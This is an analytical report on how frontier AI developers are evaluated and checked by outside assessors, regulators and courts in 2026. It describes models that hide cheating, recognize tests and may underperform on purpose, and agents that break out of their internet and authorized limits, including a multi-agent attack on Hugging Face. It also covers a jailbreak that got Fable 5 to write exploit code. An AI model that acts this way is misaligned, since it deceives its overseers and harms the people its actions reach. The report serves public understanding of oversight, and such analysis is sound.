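Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders. He has a grievance, but he also knows better than most what the investigators asked for. Whatever the reason for the firings, remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

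OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

Both companies worry that evaluators might take valuable methods to a rival, and the information evaluators most need may be what a competitor would like to copy. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that explaining what drives its speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a stronger reason for secrecy than ordinary commercial interest, because publishing the evidence could increase the risk that METR was measuring.

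Evaluators can also be a security risk. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key that worked only for public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR says in its *Updates* that it believes they reached nothing sensitive. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during tests at two outside partners.

These risks justify company laptops, locked rooms and limits on copying, but they are a weaker reason to keep evaluators from talking to staff. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that safety assessors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets. A government inspector with legal duties of confidentiality could also read the evidence behind a redaction, without publishing it, and judge whether the redaction was necessary.

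### Who pays the evaluators

METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September under an unpaid agreement. METR (2026) reports that it had ten business days of access and that Anthropic could review and edit the text, though METR signed off on the final version. Donors can fund such work, and by August METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. OpenAI compensates some outside assessors with money or subsidized computing power and doesn't tie payment to the results, according to a summary of its 2025 policy by the marketing firm Stan Ventures.

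An evaluator that refuses the company's money avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs the company's permission to do its work. Unlike the plants under Gujarat's new audit rules, AI developers still choose their evaluators. METR attributed its restraint in the Frontier Risk Report to its need for good relations with developers, which suggests that access can influence an evaluator much as a fee would.

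An assessor that might sell itself to its client also has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it. The Information reported, according to Zvi, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, and that people wait before moving from an auditor to a company it has audited, or from the company to the auditor.

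Embedded evaluators can also become friends with the staff they assess. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks find it harder to criticize them. But he also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it's hard to give them that access without friendships forming. A developer could reduce the problem by bringing in a different organization every year or two, as long as the new evaluators had time to learn the systems.

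### Models that recognize a test

Like hospital staff during an inspection, a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, and evaluators can't always tell whether it has.

Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would fail questions on purpose. It gave the model an incentive to do so by using a setting where high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 answered almost everything correctly. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the versions without that incentive, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The scores alone therefore can't show whether the model is honest or recognized a test of honesty.

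In August Transluce reported that models adapt their answers to who they think is asking. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI laboratory. An embedded evaluator with a company account might therefore see a slightly more careful model than a customer would. Written reasoning may not remain useful for detecting this, because older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, and newer ones no longer did.

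Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by studying what models did when nobody was testing them. Apollo will look at records of OpenAI's internal use, and METR at records of a training run. Chiodo favours this kind of sampling. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that it can't reveal a problem before it happens. Records won't show that a model would do something dangerous if it has never had the chance, so evaluators also need tests.

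Evaluators can also find it hard to interpret an improvement in a model's behaviour. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated openly and sometimes concealed its cheating. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI's monitoring had caught such behaviour and OpenAI had shared the incidents. But METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to evade detection, and that nobody could tell without deep access to the company's systems.

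### Results that go out of date

An audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, because the company keeps changing the model and the software around it. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood tested it. Their summary, published on 22 October, described the system as it stood on 21 July. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, three-month-old findings about them are about as dated as six-month-old findings used to be.

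Brundage and his co-authors propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A conclusion might apply, for example, only until the company releases a new model or gives its agents internet access. Evaluators would periodically review matters that change more slowly, such as who can overrule the safety team. An annual audit like the one in Illinois seems adequate for those matters but far too infrequent for a model's abilities.

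Even fresh measurements are becoming less precise. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol the answer depended on how METR treated cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
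| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. When an outside evaluator's own test stops working, the evaluator depends more on the company's information, which moves it down the assurance scale.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, based on METR's tests of public models, the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Anthropic's own index of test results gave a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.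 METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

### AI that reads the evidence

The Hugging Face investigators had more than 1,000 very long transcripts. Three people working 14 hours a day for six days would have had about 15 minutes to read each one, so the investigators used AI to do much of the reading. These models resembled those under investigation, and Wijk said they were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. Greenblatt found that the summaries the models wrote were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

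More time on site would have helped, but probably not enough. Agents can produce text much faster than people can read it, and an evaluator who stays for four months will have far more than 1,000 transcripts to read.

Evaluators could at least measure how often the AI makes mistakes. Suppose it summarizes 1,000 transcripts and people carefully reread 50 of them, chosen at random. If they find serious mistakes in five summaries, the error rate for the whole set is probably between 3 and 22 per cent. That range is wide, but a reader could use it to decide how much weight to give the findings.

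But a random sample will usually miss rare events, just as it misses rare faults in products. To find rare events, evaluators would do better to compare the AI's summaries with something the agents didn't write, such as network records, and read every transcript where the two don't match.

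## Who can stop an AI developer whose controls fail

METR and Redwood could tell OpenAI about the gaps in its monitoring, but they couldn't make it pause training until it closed them. Officials haven't delegated enforcement to AI developers, so they can't take it back if they lose trust in one. They have to stop the developer from selling, training or using a model. Officials in Brussels, Washington and California have each tried or prepared to do some of this, and the companies have sometimes done it themselves.

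### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office normally begins by asking the company questions. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office evaluate the model itself if the answers don't show whether the company complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the office can demand more access than METR gets at Anthropic, including the model's weights and any access that the company's own employees have. The company may also have to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did.

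Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for measures against a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A company that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

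The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. It must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. It can reopen a closed case if the company broke its commitments or supplied misleading information. Article 93 sets no conditions for returning a withdrawn model to the market, though binding commitments could serve that purpose.

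So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they'd had and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The Commission's emergency powers are of limited use if it has to learn of incidents from the press.

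### The export order of June 2026

The US government has already taken a model off the market, using a power meant for another purpose. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

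The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that this could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company had an interest in that result, but the government could have repeated the tests.

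The department eased the order in stages, letting some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the order led to an 18-day shutdown and a fix for one technique, and a request with a short deadline might have been enough. Sacks, however, says officials had tried a request first.

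The letter gave no details of the danger. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that the department publish what the threat was and the steps needed to remove it. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require such a review. The FAA couldn't produce its criteria for returning Boeing's certificates either, but it had at least withdrawn them under a law written for aircraft.

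Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Fable 5's users also never receive the model's weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

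Whatever its legal merits, the order seems to have made later requests easier to enforce. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials cleared a broad launch in July. Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like the government "picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

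### State fines and California's lawsuit

California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to report an incident or to follow the company's own framework. New York's law sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. SB 53 does not let the attorney general take a model off the market.

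On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two older and broader laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. He called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, that number comes from OpenAI's reports to his office that it had lost control of agents during testing, and doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

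OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesman pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

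The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. Counting misled customers instead could make the total far higher. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants a judge to order it to change its practices.

That order could matter more than the money, because a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI trains and tests its models and punish the company for ignoring them. But the state filed its suit four months after the attack and still has to persuade the court. Unless a judge grants a temporary order, OpenAI could build several more models before a final order takes effect.

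A few days before California's suit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, seeking the more drastic remedy of a pause in AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

### Pauses the companies chose

So far, AI companies have stopped more training themselves than any government has. In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing because its next model, Astra, was approaching the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objects that the company was supposed to specify safeguards for critical models before it had such a model, but improvised them for Astra.

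After an agent got past the internet restrictions on a training run in September, OpenAI said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools, including training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

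A company can act on its own logs within hours, without having to prove anything to a judge. It also decides when to resume training after a pause. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and outsiders can't easily check that confidence.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety rulebook, in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The revision may be more honest, since a promise a company expects to break protects nobody. But it makes a pause depend partly on how close competitors are, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. Anthropic did pause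 some training six months later, so the change hasn't ruled out smaller pauses.

### What a board committee can order

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and has these powers under agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back.

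The committee's members work part time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. All the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sit on the board of the company they oversee. OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could stop a training run as well as a release. Outsiders also don't know whether anyone told the committee about the message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

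The committees that the White House accord calls for may be weaker, because a board committee has only the powers that its board or the company's charter gives it. A committee that can ask for explanations but can't delay or stop a launch would still satisfy much of the accord.

The nonprofit can also remove the company's directors, who can dismiss its executives. No government power used so far lets officials remove a named manager, as bank supervisors can. Removal can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

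### Models that never leave the company

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a power to block sales would have come too late. Most existing powers are weakest during internal testing.

| Power | Evidence needed | Smaller steps available | How it ends | Reach over internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | An apparent breach for emergency measures; a substantiated concern for risk measures | Questions, evaluation, binding commitments | Closing decision, which it can reverse | Weak |
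| US export order | None published | Access for selected partners | Commerce Department's decision | Foreign employees only |
| SB 53 fines | Breach of the company's framework or of a reporting duty | Size of the fine | Payment | Partial |
| Court order sought by California | Proof in court | Conditions set by a judge | Judge's decision | Potentially full |
| Company's own pause | Whatever management accepts | Any | Management's decision | Full |

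The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. The Commission can prevent a launch, but it would find it harder to stop a training run. The US order did apply inside the company, but it restricted access by nationality instead of addressing the danger. It would have let an American employee keep using Mythos 5 while barring a foreign engineer who knew how to fix the safeguards. Rozenshtein warned that export controls could shut out some of the researchers needed for the repair.

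State law covers internal use of AI models mainly through the promises a company makes in its own framework. OpenAI has two frameworks. According to Not For Private Gain, the first, its Preparedness Framework, covers models used internally and calls for a halt to development at the critical level. The second, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, is narrower and applies largely to released models. OpenAI risks a fine for breaking the second framework, so its promise to halt development, which is in the first, has less legal force.

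### Who would do the work instead

FAA inspectors could take over issuing Boeing's final certificates, but nobody could do the same for most of an AI developer's work. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Keeping one person on watch day and night takes about five employees. If all 36 did nothing but watch agents, about seven could be on watch at any time, across all the developers they oversee. The attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend and involved 700 agents.

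The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider whether they have contracted with any developer in the previous 12 months. A strict reading would exclude METR and Apollo, which have some of the most experience, while a lenient one would admit evaluators who depend on the companies for access.

It would be more realistic for officials to take over only the decision to restart, by testing a few specific repairs, and leave the daily monitoring to the company. Anthropic and the government split the work similarly in June, when Anthropic built the new classifier and government researchers tested it, which took days rather than months. If officials no longer trusted a company even to do the daily monitoring, a court could appoint an outside monitor at the company's expense, as American courts sometimes do after corporate crimes. The monitor would still need enough skilled staff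 to understand the systems.

### Whether rivalry makes a stop hard to believe

Suppose a developer finds a fault in its monitoring. It expects to lose $500 million through accidents and lawsuits if it keeps training, $1 billion in customers who move to a rival if it pauses alone, and $200 million if its rivals pause too. It would therefore join a pause that covered everyone, but it wouldn't pause alone. A $1.2 billion fine for continuing would change that decision only if the fine were at least 42 per cent likely, and a $1 million fine wouldn't change it even if the fine were certain.

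The numbers are invented, and real companies did stop in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. But they stopped where they could afford to. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had just begun selling GPT-6 Astra and could keep selling it. Giving up its only leading model would have cost much more.

Governments have similar reasons to hesitate. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a judge or governor might be less willing to see OpenAI's training stop for a year. Rozenshtein thought the federal government wanted a quick settlement with Anthropic partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry.

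Competition from China makes stopping a developer harder. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were sound, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. Withdrawing a model protects people better when no rival model has the same ability, but a government that thinks it is in a race will be most reluctant to lose such a model. In June, the US government restored Mythos 5 first, the model with fewer safeguards, for selected American organizations.

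A short stop with a stated end is therefore easier to believe than an open-ended one. Washington has shown that it will put up with a stop of 18 days, but not that it would put up with one of six months or treat a company it liked the same way. When Rozenshtein wrote, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

### A licence that officials can suspend

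Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to write the standards and procedure if the federal government is going to switch models on and off.

A licence could fix several of the problems above. Congress could require one for training and internal use as well as sales. Every American developer would need one, so a company that stopped to meet a condition would know that its domestic rivals had to meet it too. Officials could suspend part of the licence, such as permission to give agents internet access, and leave the rest in force. The requirement would still not cover Chinese developers unless they wanted to sell in the United States.

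The conditions for suspending a licence would be hard to write. Anthropic argued that if any narrow way around a model's safeguards were grounds for a recall, no developer could release anything. It has proposed scoring such weaknesses by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help, and how easy they are to find and use. A regulator could suspend a developer's licence if a weakness scored above a certain level. But companies that expect to be scored are drafting the scale, so someone independent would need to check it against real attacks.

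*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the United States already has licensing, but without rules. In his executive order of 2 June, the president disclaimed any mandatory licence for new models. The export order followed ten days later, and in August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models that it declined to publish. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, points out that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse the other. It has no evidence that they have done so, but it is concerned that nobody outside the government could find out if they did.

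The administration's dispute with Anthropic gives grounds for this worry. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" months earlier, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the export order. Officials may still have had good reasons for the order, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly. Without published reasons, neither Anthropic nor its competitors can tell a safety decision from a punishment, so they may learn to please officials instead of fixing their controls.

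According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), OpenAI opposes making government control over who gets access to new models the long-term default. A formal licence wouldn't remove that objection, and it could favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Officials also need to move quickly, and to keep some details secret because publishing a way past a model's safeguards would help attackers.

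Congress could let officials suspend a model at once for a few weeks, with a judge reviewing the secret evidence before any extension. The Center for American Progress likewise favours a temporary power, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. Officials could keep the technique that defeated the model's controls confidential and still publish what the company must do to have the suspension lifted, such as blocking the technique in 99 per cent of independent tests.
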